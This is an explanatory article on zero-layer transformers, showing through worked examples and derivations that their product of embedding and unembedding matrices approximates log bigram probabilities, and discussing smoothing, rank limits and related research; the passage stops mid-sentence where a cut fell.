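# Zero-layer transformers: language models made only of an embedding and an unembedding matrix

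## What is a zero-layer transformer?

A zero-layer transformer is a language model made of two matrices. The first holds a vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model looks up the current token's vector and multiplies it by the second matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, normally has a stack of layers between these two matrices, but a zero-layer transformer has none. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named the model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

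The model uses only the current token to predict the next one, so at best it can reproduce how often each token follows another. It generates poor text, but it is of theoretical interest because a person can work through all of it by hand and every larger transformer contains the same product of two matrices.

### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. In practice, models use tokens instead of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, often with a space attached, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the textbook's example, the German title of Einstein's paper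 on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. The vocabulary is the set of all tokens, and V is its size. Elhage and colleagues used a V of about 50,000.

A neural language model does not produce probabilities directly. It first produces one real number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the results:

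P(b) = exp(logit of b) / (sum over all tokens c of exp(logit of c))

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is ln 2 higher than another's is twice as likely.

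Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The usual measure is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the textbook's example, the surprisal is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if "all" comes next, and −ln 0.08, or 2.53, if "that" comes next. The average surprisal over a text is the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers in its matrices, to reduce this loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer at every position.

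### What the layers of a transformer do

A transformer first replaces each input token with a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. These vectors are the columns of the embedding matrix W_E, which has d rows and V columns. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more of them (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, in an earlier draft of their textbook's chapter on transformers). Each block has an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layer. The attention layer compares the current token's vector with the vectors of the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and computes a weighted sum of information drawn from them. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each layer adds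 its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U, with V rows and d columns, turns the sum into V logits.

Attention is the only one of these components that brings in information from other tokens. Everything else in the network acts on the vector of a single position.

### Removing the blocks

The derivation of the zero-layer model takes a few lines. Let t be the one-hot vector of the current token a: a column of V numbers, all zero except for a 1 in row a. Multiplying W_E by t picks out column a, so a table lookup and a matrix multiplication amount to the same thing here. Leaving aside some details that come up below, a transformer with L blocks computes

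x_0 = W_E t

x_l = x_(l−1) + (attention output of block l) + (MLP output of block l), for l = 1, ..., L

logits = W_U x_L

With L = 0 the middle line disappears. The vector that reaches the unembedding is then x_0 itself, and the logits are W_U W_E t. Elhage and colleagues write the whole model as

T = W_U W_E

T is a table with V rows and V columns. The entry in row b and column a is the dot product of row b of W_U with column a of W_E, and it is the logit of next token b when the current token is a. The model's prediction after token a is the softmax of column a. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but a program never needs to compute the whole table because it can use W_E and W_U directly. Together, those matrices have about 77 million entries at a width of 768, the width of most of the small models in the Anthropic study.

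A zero-layer transformer predicts the next token from the current token alone. Given "so long and thanks for", it uses only "for", so it would make the same prediction after "what are you looking for". A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and Elhage and colleagues conclude that the optimal W_U W_E approximates the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. A bigram model keeps a probability for every possible follower of "green", including the rare ones, and the zero-layer transformer likewise gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022), written for lay readers, describes a bigram model slightly too narrowly, as one that notes which word most often follows "green", perhaps "grass", and memorises it.

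### A model with three tokens

A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a width of d = 1 are enough to run the model by hand. The embedding matrix then has one row and three columns, and the unembedding matrix has three rows and one column. Take

W_E = [ln 2, ln 6, ln(2/3)]

W_U = [1, 0, 0] transposed

Suppose the current token is B. The lookup returns the second column of W_E, which is the single number ln 6, or about 1.79. Multiplying by W_U gives logits of 1.79 for A and 0 for B and C. Exponentiating the logits gives 6, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, and dividing by 8 gives the probabilities 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the current token is A, the exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 4. If it is C, they are 2/3, 1 and 1, which sum to 8/3.

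| Current token | Vector | Logits of A, B, C | P(next is A) | P(next is B) | P(next is C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 1.79, 0, 0 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| C | ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 | −0.41, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

B and C have equal probabilities in every row because the second and third entries of W_U are equal. A token's vector in this model therefore determines only how likely A is to come next.

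On the text B A C A, the model makes three predictions. It gives A a probability of 3/4 after B, C a probability of 1/4 after A, and A a probability of 1/4 after C. The loss is the average of their surprisals, 0.29, 1.39 and 1.39, which is 1.02. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/3 would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, on any text. The three-token model therefore does slightly better than uniform guessing on this very short text.

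To generate text, a program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, makes it the current token, and repeats. If the current token is B, the next token is A three times out of four. If A is drawn, the probabilities for the token after it depend only on A.

### Biases, layer normalisation and positions

Real transformers have parts that the formula T = W_U W_E leaves out. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the forward pass of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 in eleven lines of pseudocode, six of which are the loop over the blocks. Deleting the loop leaves a program that looks up the current token's vector, adds a vector for the token's position in the text, normalises the sum, multiplies by the unembedding matrix and applies the softmax. The formula omits the position vector and the normalisation.

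Biases are the easiest of the omitted parts to handle. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. Most of a transformer's biases are inside the blocks and are removed with them, but some models might add one to the logits, which would make a given next token more or less likely after every current token. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model without biases can imitate one with them by using an extra coordinate that always equals 1. In the three-token model, this means adding a second row (1, 1, 1) to W_E and a second column to W_U. If that column is (0, 0, ln 2), C becomes twice as likely as B after every token, and the probabilities after B change from 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 to 6/9, 1/9, 2/9. The width grows from 1 to 2, and the model is still a product of two matrices.

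Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. The division is not linear, which complicates the analysis of deep models, where the size of the residual stream depends on the context. In a zero-layer transformer, the input to the normalisation is always a column of W_E, so there are only V possible inputs, and one can normalise all V columns in advance and store the results in a new embedding matrix. The map still depends only on the current token and has the form W_U W_E, with the new matrix in place of the old. Elhage and colleagues use the same shortcut for the first attention layer of their one-layer models.

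Layer normalisation restricts which vectors are possible, severely so at very small widths. With d = 1, the mean equals the single coordinate and the standard deviation is zero, so the pseudocode of Phuong and Hutter divides zero by zero. The three-token model above therefore works only without layer normalisation. At d = 2, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns every vector with two different coordinates into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so almost all tokens would get one of just two predictions. Some models use a simpler variant, root mean square normalisation, which doesn't subtract the mean. At d = 1 this variant keeps only the sign of the number, so A and B, whose vectors are both positive, would get identical predictions. Real models have widths in the hundreds or thousands, where fixing the mean and the overall size removes only two of the d degrees of freedom.

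Position is the one omitted part that can change what the model is a function of. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, stored in a matrix W_P, and adds it to the vector of the token. Without normalisation, the logits for current token a at position i are then

W_U (column a of W_E) + W_U (column i of W_P)

The second term shifts the logits by an amount that depends only on the position. Suppose the three-token model had a position vector of ln 2 for the first position and 0 for all later ones. After a B at the start of a text, the logit of A would be ln 6 + ln 2 = ln 12, and the probability of A would be 12/14, or 6/7. After a B anywhere else, the probability would still be 3/4. Such a model could learn that certain tokens tend to appear near the beginning of documents. It still could not take earlier tokens into account, because the position vector does not depend on them. If the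 model normalises the sum of the two vectors, the effects of token and position no longer separate into two terms, but the prediction still depends only on the current token and its position.

Many transformers instead use relative position methods, which often work inside the attention layers, so removing those layers also removes the position information. Elhage and colleagues used a method of this general kind. Their models add position information only where an attention head computes its weights, and none of it enters the residual stream. The formula for their zero-layer model, T = W_U W_E, therefore needs no correction for position.

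### Why the Anthropic group started here

Elhage and colleagues were doing mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's parameters what computation it performs, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would help explain harmful behaviour in language models and perhaps anticipate it. Large language models are very complex (GPT-3 has 96 layers), and the group found it more productive to "start with the simplest possible models and work our way up from there". The zero-layer transformer is the simplest of these models, and the study covers it only briefly before moving on to models with one and two layers of attention.

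Adding one layer at a time shows what each layer contributes. Quanta Magazine gives the example of the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", with each word treated as a token. A zero-layer model uses only the final "Doctor", so it can only favour words that usually follow "Doctor". In a model with one attention layer, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in the layer) can find a common surname earlier in the prompt, here "Smith", and raise its logit. This relies on associations learned in training, so it fails if the doctor has a made-up name such as "Gigamuru". A model with two attention layers can handle made-up names too. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, and a head in the second layer finds the word that followed the earlier "Doctor" and copies it.

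When layers are added, the product W_U W_E remains as the direct path, the term in which the embedding reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. This is the main reason Elhage and colleagues give for considering the zero-layer case. The name is still in use. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of the parts of trained transformers that produce bigram predictions, refers to "zero-layer Transformers" and credits the description of their W_U W_E structure to Elhage and colleagues' Anthropic paper.

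Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their models because they had much less success understanding MLPs, and they called this omission a major weakness. It doesn't affect the zero-layer model, because a transformer with no blocks is the same whether its blocks would have contained only attention or both attention and MLPs.

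## What is the best such a model can do, and what does it miss?

A zero-layer transformer's prediction depends only on the current token, so any given text determines the best table of logits and the lowest loss the model can reach.

### Why the optimum is the bigram table

Let P(a) be the fraction of positions in the training text where the current token is a, and let P(b|a) be the fraction of those positions where b comes next. The bigram table holds P(b|a) for every pair of tokens. Let Q(b|a) be the model's probability for b after a, which is entry b of the softmax of column a of W_U W_E. Grouping the positions by current token turns the cross-entropy loss into

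loss = sum over a of P(a) L(a)

L(a) = −(sum over b of P(b|a) ln Q(b|a))

Only column a of W_U W_E affects L(a). If the model is wide enough to set every column independently, one can therefore minimise the loss for one current token at a time. Adding and subtracting ln P(b|a) splits L(a) into two parts:

L(a) = −(sum over b of P(b|a) ln P(b|a)) + (sum over b of P(b|a) ln [P(b|a) / Q(b|a)])

The first part is the entropy of the next token after a. It is a property of the text, and no choice of weights changes it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the bigram probabilities and the model's probabilities, and it is never negative. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Setting x = Q(b|a) / P(b|a) and summing over the tokens b that do follow a gives

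sum of P(b|a) ln [Q(b|a) / P(b|a)] ≤ sum of [Q(b|a) − P(b|a)] ≤ 0

The last step holds because the P(b|a) sum to 1 and the Q(b|a) sum to at most 1. The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if Q(b|a) = P(b|a) for every b. Each L(a) is therefore smallest when the softmax of column a equals row a of the bigram table, and the whole loss is smallest when this holds for every a.

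Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives the logits themselves. The logit of b after a must be

ln P(b|a) + c(a)

where c(a) can be any number that depends on a but not on b. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states the same relation for language models in general: logits are log-probabilities up to one constant that all candidate tokens share. In the three-token model above, the logits after B were ln 6, 0 and 0. These are the logarithms of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8 with ln 8 added to each. The constant is ln 4 after A and ln(8/3) after C.

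*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) splits the loss the same way for contexts of any fixed length. The zero-layer transformer is the case with a one-token context.

### The lowest possible loss

At the optimum the KL terms vanish and only the entropies remain. The lowest loss is their average, with each current token counted as often as it occurs:

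floor = −(sum over a of P(a) × sum over b of P(b|a) ln P(b|a))

Such a model's average cross-entropy loss can't go below the conditional entropy of the next token given the current one. This entropy is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a long text follows the probabilities of the three-token model exactly, and A, B and C make up 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of its tokens. Text generated from the table settles into these frequencies.

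| Current token | Frequency | P(next is A, B, C) | Entropy of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 bits |
| B | 1/4 | 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.06 bits |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 | 1.56 bits |

The average loss is 0.75 + 0.27 + 0.39, or about 1.41 bits per token. A model that ignored even the current token could do no better than predict the overall token frequencies every time, for a loss of 1.5 bits per token. After A, it does just as well, because the overall frequencies happen to equal the first row of the table. After B or C, its loss is 0.19 bits higher. Half of all positions come after B or C, so the average difference is 0.09 bits.

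The floor per token depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose a tokeniser splits every A into two pieces, A1 and A2. A2 always follows A1, so a third of the predictions now have no uncertainty, and the floor falls from 1.41 to 0.94 bits per token. But the text also has one and a half times as many tokens, so the total is the same and the text is just as hard to predict as before. *TokEval* (2026), a software suite for comparing tokenisers, includes this conditional entropy among its metrics as "bigram entropy". A low value can be a sign that a tokeniser breaks words into too many pieces, as often happens with a language it wasn't trained on.

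To compare models with different tokenisers, researchers often divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) counted tokens and pairs of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of English text, using the tokeniser of the Pythia language models. The entropy was 2.89 bits per byte for single tokens and 2.04 for bigrams. On that corpus, access to the current token therefore reduces the lowest possible loss by about 29%, and no zero-layer transformer with the same tokeniser can get below 2.04 bits per byte.

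### Pairs that never occur in the training text

If b never follows a in the training text, P(b|a) is zero and the ideal logit is minus infinity. The softmax of finite logits is never zero, so a model with finite weights always has a training loss above the floor, as Thrampoulidis notes. The loss can get arbitrarily close to the floor as the weights grow.

This affects most of the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but a training text of 480 million tokens can contain at most 480 million of them, so more than four fifths never appear in it.

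To see what happens as the weights grow, suppose B occurs four times in a short training text, followed three times by A, once by B and never by C. Logits of ln 3 for A and 0 for B give the correct 3-to-1 ratio between their probabilities, which leaves only the logit of C to choose.

| Logit of C after B | Training loss above the floor, after B | Surprisal if C follows B in a new text |
|---|---|---|
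| 0 | 0.22 nats | 1.6 nats |
| −5 | 0.0017 nats | 6.4 nats |
| −10 | 0.00001 nats | 11.4 nats |

If a pair of tokens never occurs in the training text, lowering its logit from −5 to −10 barely reduces the training loss, but it adds 5 nats to the surprisal if the pair appears in new text. At minus infinity, a single appearance would make the loss infinite. Whether the low probability is a mistake depends on why the pair was missing. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that some zero counts are accidents of a limited sample, while others reflect the language, because many tokens are not valid continuations of a given context. The counts alone do not distinguish the two cases.

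Count-based bigram models have the same problem more severely, because dividing counts gives unseen pairs a probability of exactly zero. The usual remedy is smoothing, which moves some probability from seen pairs to unseen ones. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) uses three standard methods. Add-λ smoothing adds a constant λ to every count before dividing. Absolute discounting subtracts a constant from every count above zero and redistributes the amount subtracted according to the overall token frequencies. Witten–Bell smoothing mixes the bigram probabilities with the overall frequencies and gives the frequencies more weight after tokens that have had many different followers. The two can also be mixed with a fixed weight, as *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) does with trigram, bigram and single-token probabilities. For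 the four occurrences of B, with overall frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, these methods give the following probabilities.

| Method | P(A after B) | P(B after B) | P(C after B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Add-λ, λ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Absolute discounting, constant 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Witten–Bell | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Fixed mixture, weight 0.8 on bigrams | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

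A sufficiently wide zero-layer transformer can represent any of these smoothed tables exactly, since all their entries have finite logarithms. But only the unsmoothed table minimizes the loss on the training text. The model still does some smoothing because training stops while the weights are finite, which keeps every probability above zero. A model much narrower than its vocabulary also can't set each entry of the table separately, so tokens with similar vectors get similar predictions.

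Such sharing helps only if the true probabilities have a matching structure. Svete and colleagues tested this by training full transformers on strings from randomly generated n-gram models, which predict each token from the previous n − 1. When every context had its own arbitrary probabilities, counting was clearly more accurate. With n = 6 and 16 symbols, the KL divergence from the true model was about 50 for the best counting method and 86 for the transformers. When the generating model computed its probabilities from shared vectors, the transformers were usually more accurate on the larger problems. With n = 8 and 64 symbols, their divergence was about 10, against 26 for counting. Real bigram tables presumably lie between these two cases, since "Monday" and "Tuesday" are followed by similar words but many fixed phrases follow no general pattern.

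### What the earlier tokens would add

An ideal model with access to the whole context would predict the true probabilities of the next token given everything before it. Its loss would be the conditional entropy of the next token given the current token and all the earlier ones. The gap between this and the zero-layer floor is

H(next | current) − H(next | current, earlier) = I(next; earlier | current)

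where H stands for conditional entropy. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the next token and the earlier tokens, given the current one. It measures how much the earlier tokens reduce the uncertainty that remains once one has the current token, and it is zero only if they are of no further use.

The gap is also the average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities given the full context and the current token's row of the bigram table. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes what happens when no setting of a model's parameters matches the true distribution. Training then approaches the closest distribution the model can express, measured by KL divergence. For a zero-layer transformer, that distribution is the bigram table, and the remaining distance is the mutual information above. More data or longer training would not reduce it.

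Subject–verb agreement is a simple example of what a zero-layer transformer misses. In "the keys on the old table were missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the model predicts the word after "table" from "table" alone. If "was" follows "table" ten times as often as "were" in the training text, the model gives "was" ten times the probability of "were". It makes the same prediction after "the key on the old table", where "was" is correct.

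The gap can be much larger for names. Suppose a corpus of stories has a thousand equally common character names, and a certain token is always followed by one of them. The zero-layer transformer can do no better than give each name a probability of 1/1000, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits. If the story so far has only two characters, both equally likely to be named next, a model that uses earlier tokens can give each a probability of 1/2, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. Using the earlier tokens therefore lowers the surprisal at that position by about 9 bits.

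Closing a quotation correctly requires remembering only which mark opened it. Suppose that half the books in a corpus put speech in single quotation marks and half in double ones, and that an exclamation mark in speech always ends the quotation. After the exclamation mark, the bigram table gives each closing mark a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Access to the opening mark would reduce this loss to zero. If such positions make up one token in a hundred, they add only 0.01 bits to the average loss, even though the model picks the wrong mark half the time. Average loss can therefore understate how badly a model handles a rule that rarely applies.

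Text thousands of characters back can still help predict what comes next. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the mean surprisal per character of long texts as four open transformers were given more context. On C4, a large collection of web pages, surprisal was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context. Claude Shannon, who had asked people to guess the next letter of a text, thought that the benefit of more context levelled off at about 100 characters. A token in the four models averages four to five characters, so a zero-layer transformer with similar tokens, which sees only the current token, misses nearly all of the useful context.

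Scheibner and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in average uncertainty to a growing number of tokens that a long context makes almost certain, and the other half to a general shift towards lower uncertainty. The benefit of a longer context also depended on the kind of text and seemed to level off for poetry. A model's mean surprisal is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy of the text, so a falling curve could in principle reflect how well the models use context rather than the text itself. To check this without a model, the researchers counted pairs of characters at fixed distances and found small correlations across thousands of characters.

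A zero-layer transformer generates text with no comparable long-range structure, because each token directly influences only the next one. In the three-token model, a token's influence is gone after two steps, so the token after next is A with probability 1/2 whatever the current token is.

### A comparison on the same text

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a transformer with bigram predictions on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that a larger language model wrote. Nguyen trained a 12-layer transformer with 160 million parameters on the set's 480 million tokens, and counted how often short sequences of the same tokens occurred in the training stories. On stories outside the training set, the transformer's loss was about 1.11 nats (1.6 bits) per token, roughly that of a uniform choice among three tokens. Its most probable token was correct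 69.6% of the time.

Nguyen then checked how often a rule based on counts gave the same most probable token as the transformer. The first comparison used a back-off rule, which predicts from the longest recent context, up to a maximum length, that occurred in the training stories. With a maximum of one token, this rule is a bigram table. For the second comparison, Nguyen also allowed rules that skip tokens or treat some as wildcards, and for each prediction picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's.

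| Longest context, in tokens | Agreement of the back-off rule | Agreement of the closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 78.0% |

The second column of percentages overstates how well the rules match the transformer, because the transformer's own output was used to choose among them. This doesn't affect the row for bigrams. The bigram table and the transformer disagreed about the most probable token 70% of the time, even on stories with a small vocabulary and simple sentences.

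These percentages measure agreement, not loss, but they limit how accurate the bigram table can be. Where the two models disagree, the table can be right only if the transformer is wrong, and the transformer is wrong on about 30% of tokens. Adding the 30% of tokens where they agree puts the table's accuracy at no more than about 60%, compared with 70% for the transformer. The table would reach 60% only if it were right everywhere the transformer was wrong, so its real accuracy must be well below that.

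### A task that requires counting in context

In natural text, it is hard to separate what a model has stored from what it has picked up from the current context. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, designed an artificial task in which stored bigrams are almost useless. The task uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. If all the sequences came from a single chain, a zero-layer transformer could be an ideal predictor, because the earlier tokens would add no information. Edelman and colleagues instead drew a new table of transition probabilities for every sequence. They drew each row of the table uniformly from all probability distributions, and the first token from the chain's long-run frequencies. Most of their experiments used a vocabulary of two or three tokens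 and sequences 100 tokens long.

In the version with two tokens, X and Y, X may follow X nine times out of ten in one sequence and only one time out of ten in another. A zero-layer transformer has to make the same prediction after X in both, so the best it can do is output an average over all the tables. Chains in which X tends to repeat contain more X's, so they get more weight in the average when X is the current token. The average probability that the current token repeats is (4 ln 2 − 1)/3, or about 0.59. This gives a loss of 0.98 bits per token, barely better than the 1 bit from always giving X and Y equal probability. A predictor with access to each sequence's true table would have an average loss of about 0.69 bits.

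To do better, a model has to estimate the table from the sequence itself. With k possible tokens, the natural estimate of the probability of b after a is

(number of times b has followed a so far + 1) / (number of times any token has followed a so far + k)

This is add-λ smoothing with λ = 1, applied to one sequence instead of a whole corpus. Here the added 1 has a justification: it is the correct Bayesian estimate when all rows of the table are equally likely beforehand. (It ignores the slight information in the choice of the first token, which becomes negligible in long sequences.)

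Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers can count these pairs. Their construction has a width of 3k, which gives each position three slots of k coordinates. The first slot initially holds the one-hot vector of the position's own token, and the other two start empty.

1. The head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies that token's one-hot vector into the second slot. Every position now holds both its own token and the one before it.
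2. The head in the second layer compares the current token with the second slot of every position. It attends equally to all positions whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the average of their own tokens into the third slot.
3. The unembedding reads the third slot, which contains the fraction of times that each token has followed the current one.

In the sequence X Y X X Y X, the current token is the final X. The tokens directly after each earlier X are Y, X and Y, at positions 2, 4 and 5. The third slot therefore contains 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y.

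The softmax needs logarithms of probabilities as input to return the right probabilities, but the construction supplies the probabilities themselves. Applying the softmax to 1/3 and 2/3 gives 0.42 and 0.58, which is too close to even. Edelman and colleagues suggest stretching the output with a linear function, which only approximates a logarithm but in practice can come close to the best possible loss. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) instead adds an MLP layer that computes the logarithm. A zero-layer transformer avoids this problem because its table can store logarithms directly.

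Training led to much the same solution. The two-layer transformers of Edelman and colleagues ended up near the best possible loss, and the attention patterns in both layers matched the construction. Their predictions were uniform at first, then reflected how often each token had appeared in the sequence so far. After a long plateau, the models switched quickly to counting pairs. One-layer transformers never made this switch. Even with eight times as much training, they did not do noticeably better than a model that counts single tokens, and adding MLP layers or changing how the model represents positions made no difference. A zero-layer transformer cannot count even single tokens, since that also requires information from earlier tokens.

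The word "bigram" can refer to corpus-wide or in-context statistics. A zero-layer transformer stores corpus-wide bigrams in its weights as a single table, averaged over all the training text, and applies that table to every input. It can learn, for example, that "grass" often follows "green". In-context bigrams are counts from the current sequence, so a model has to compute them anew for each input. A zero-layer transformer can't do this, so it can't pick up that "Gigamuru" follows "Doctor" in one particular story. Larger language models use both kinds. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small language model learned bigrams early in training, where "bigrams" means corpus-wide ones.

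## How much of the bigram table fits into a narrow model?

The bigram table is the optimum for a model that can set every column of W_U W_E independently. Real models can't, because their width d is far smaller than their vocabulary. Their table of logits has rank at most d, meaning that every column can be built by scaling and adding the same d columns.

### The rank bound

Column a of W_U W_E is W_U times the embedding of a. If that embedding has coordinates x_1, ..., x_d, the column equals

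x_1 (column 1 of W_U) + ... + x_d (column d of W_U)

Each column of the logit table W_U W_E is a combination of the d columns of W_U, so the table's rank is at most d. To turn logits into log probabilities, the softmax subtracts one number from every entry of a column, which is the same as subtracting a multiple of a column of ones. Every column of the log probability table is then a combination of the d columns of W_U and the column of ones, so its rank is at most d + 1. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives this proof for language models in general, replacing the embedding with the vector that a network computes from the whole context. The general proof requires the assumption that the network can produce any vector for any context. This is true by construction in a zero-layer transformer, because each embedding is a free set of d numbers.

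The smallest width that reproduces a bigram table exactly is the rank of the table's logarithms after subtracting each column's mean from that column. Adding a constant to a column of logits doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the means don't matter. Subtracting them lowers the rank by at most one, so no model of width d can match a table whose logarithms have a rank above d + 1. A rank of d + 1 or less doesn't guarantee a match, although Godey and Artzi state the condition that way. For example, if each of three tokens has the same next-token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the log table has rank 1, but a model of width 0 can only predict uniformly.

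The three-token model above needs only d = 1 because B and C are equally likely after every token. Subtracting the log probability of C from each column leaves

row A: ln 2, ln 6, ln(2/3)

row B: 0, 0, 0

row C: 0, 0, 0

Only one row is nonzero, so the rank is 1, and that row is W_E itself. If B were three times as likely as C after B, the second row would be 0, ln 3, 0, and the rank and the width needed would both be 2. No table over three tokens needs a greater width, because a width of V − 1 is always enough: subtracting one row from every row leaves a row of zeros.

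Real models are much narrower than this. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and width of 768, the bigram table has 2.5 billion entries, 33 times as many as the 77 million in the two matrices. The matrices would have as many entries as the table only at a width of about 25,000. A table of arbitrary numbers could not fit into a model this small, but the columns of a real bigram table resemble each other, and some errors in it matter less than others.

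### Getting the most likely token right

Picking the most likely next token takes very little width. At d = 1, only the tokens with the largest and smallest entries in W_U can ever have the highest logit, but d = 2 is enough to make this possible for every token.

To see this, place the V rows of W_U at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, in any order. For each current token, look up its most likely successor in the bigram table, and make the embedding an arrow of length r that points at the successor's row. (This assumes a model without layer normalisation, which at d = 2 would leave only two possible vectors.) A token that is k places around the circle from the successor then has the logit

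r cos(2πk/V)

This is largest at k = 0, so the successor ranks first for any positive r. Godey and Artzi, who devised this construction, point out that the length r can also set the successor's probability. That probability is 1/V at r = 0 and approaches 1 as r grows, so some value of r gives exactly the probability in the bigram table.

The lengths are enormous, however. For a small angle x, cos x is about 1 − x²/2, so the logits of the successor's two neighbours on the circle are lower than its own by only

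r × 2π²/V²

In a model of width 2, the rows of W_U can be unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, with each token's embedding pointing along the row of its successor, the token that should follow it. If the embedding has length r and there are 50,257 tokens, the successor's logit exceeds those of its nearest neighbors on the circle by only about 8 billionths of r. For the successor to have a probability of 1/2, this difference must be about 0.79, so r must be about 100 million. At a width of 768, a length of 11 is enough if the rows of W_U are unit vectors in random directions, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

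| Probability of the successor | Length of the embedding, d = 2 | Length of the embedding, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 million | 10.9 |
| 0.9 | 370 million | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 680 million | 15.6 |

Single-precision arithmetic is too coarse to run the model on the circle. Near 100 million, single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so logits that differ by 0.79 usually round to the same value.

The circle model has the highest possible accuracy, but its loss is far worse than that of uniform guessing. When the successor has a probability of 1/2, each of its two neighbours on the circle gets 0.23, even if that neighbour never follows the current token. A token on the opposite side has a surprisal of about 200 million nats, compared with 10.8 nats for a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

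The circle works because none of its points is a weighted average of the others. If a token's row of W_U is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of those logits and the token never comes first. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for such tokens. They found none in the language models and some in 13 of the translation models. These were mostly rare or garbled tokens, and the researchers did not expect them to affect translation quality. Ranking all the tokens correctly is harder than getting the first one right. With four tokens and a width of 2, a model without biases can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders, and the weights determine which 12.

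### Tokens with several followers

Polynomials extend this idea to tokens with several followers. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) applies a 1985 construction to models that complete facts in a database, where one query can have several right answers. If no query has more than c right answers, 2c + 1 coordinates are enough to give every right answer a positive score and every wrong one a negative score.

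A small change to the construction makes it reproduce bigram probabilities. Give every token b a different number t_b, and let its row of W_U hold the powers t_b, t_b², ..., up to the power d. An embedding then supplies the coefficients of a polynomial, and the logits are the polynomial's values at the tokens' numbers. (The constant term is missing, but the softmax would ignore it anyway.) If the current token has c different followers in the training text, choose the polynomial

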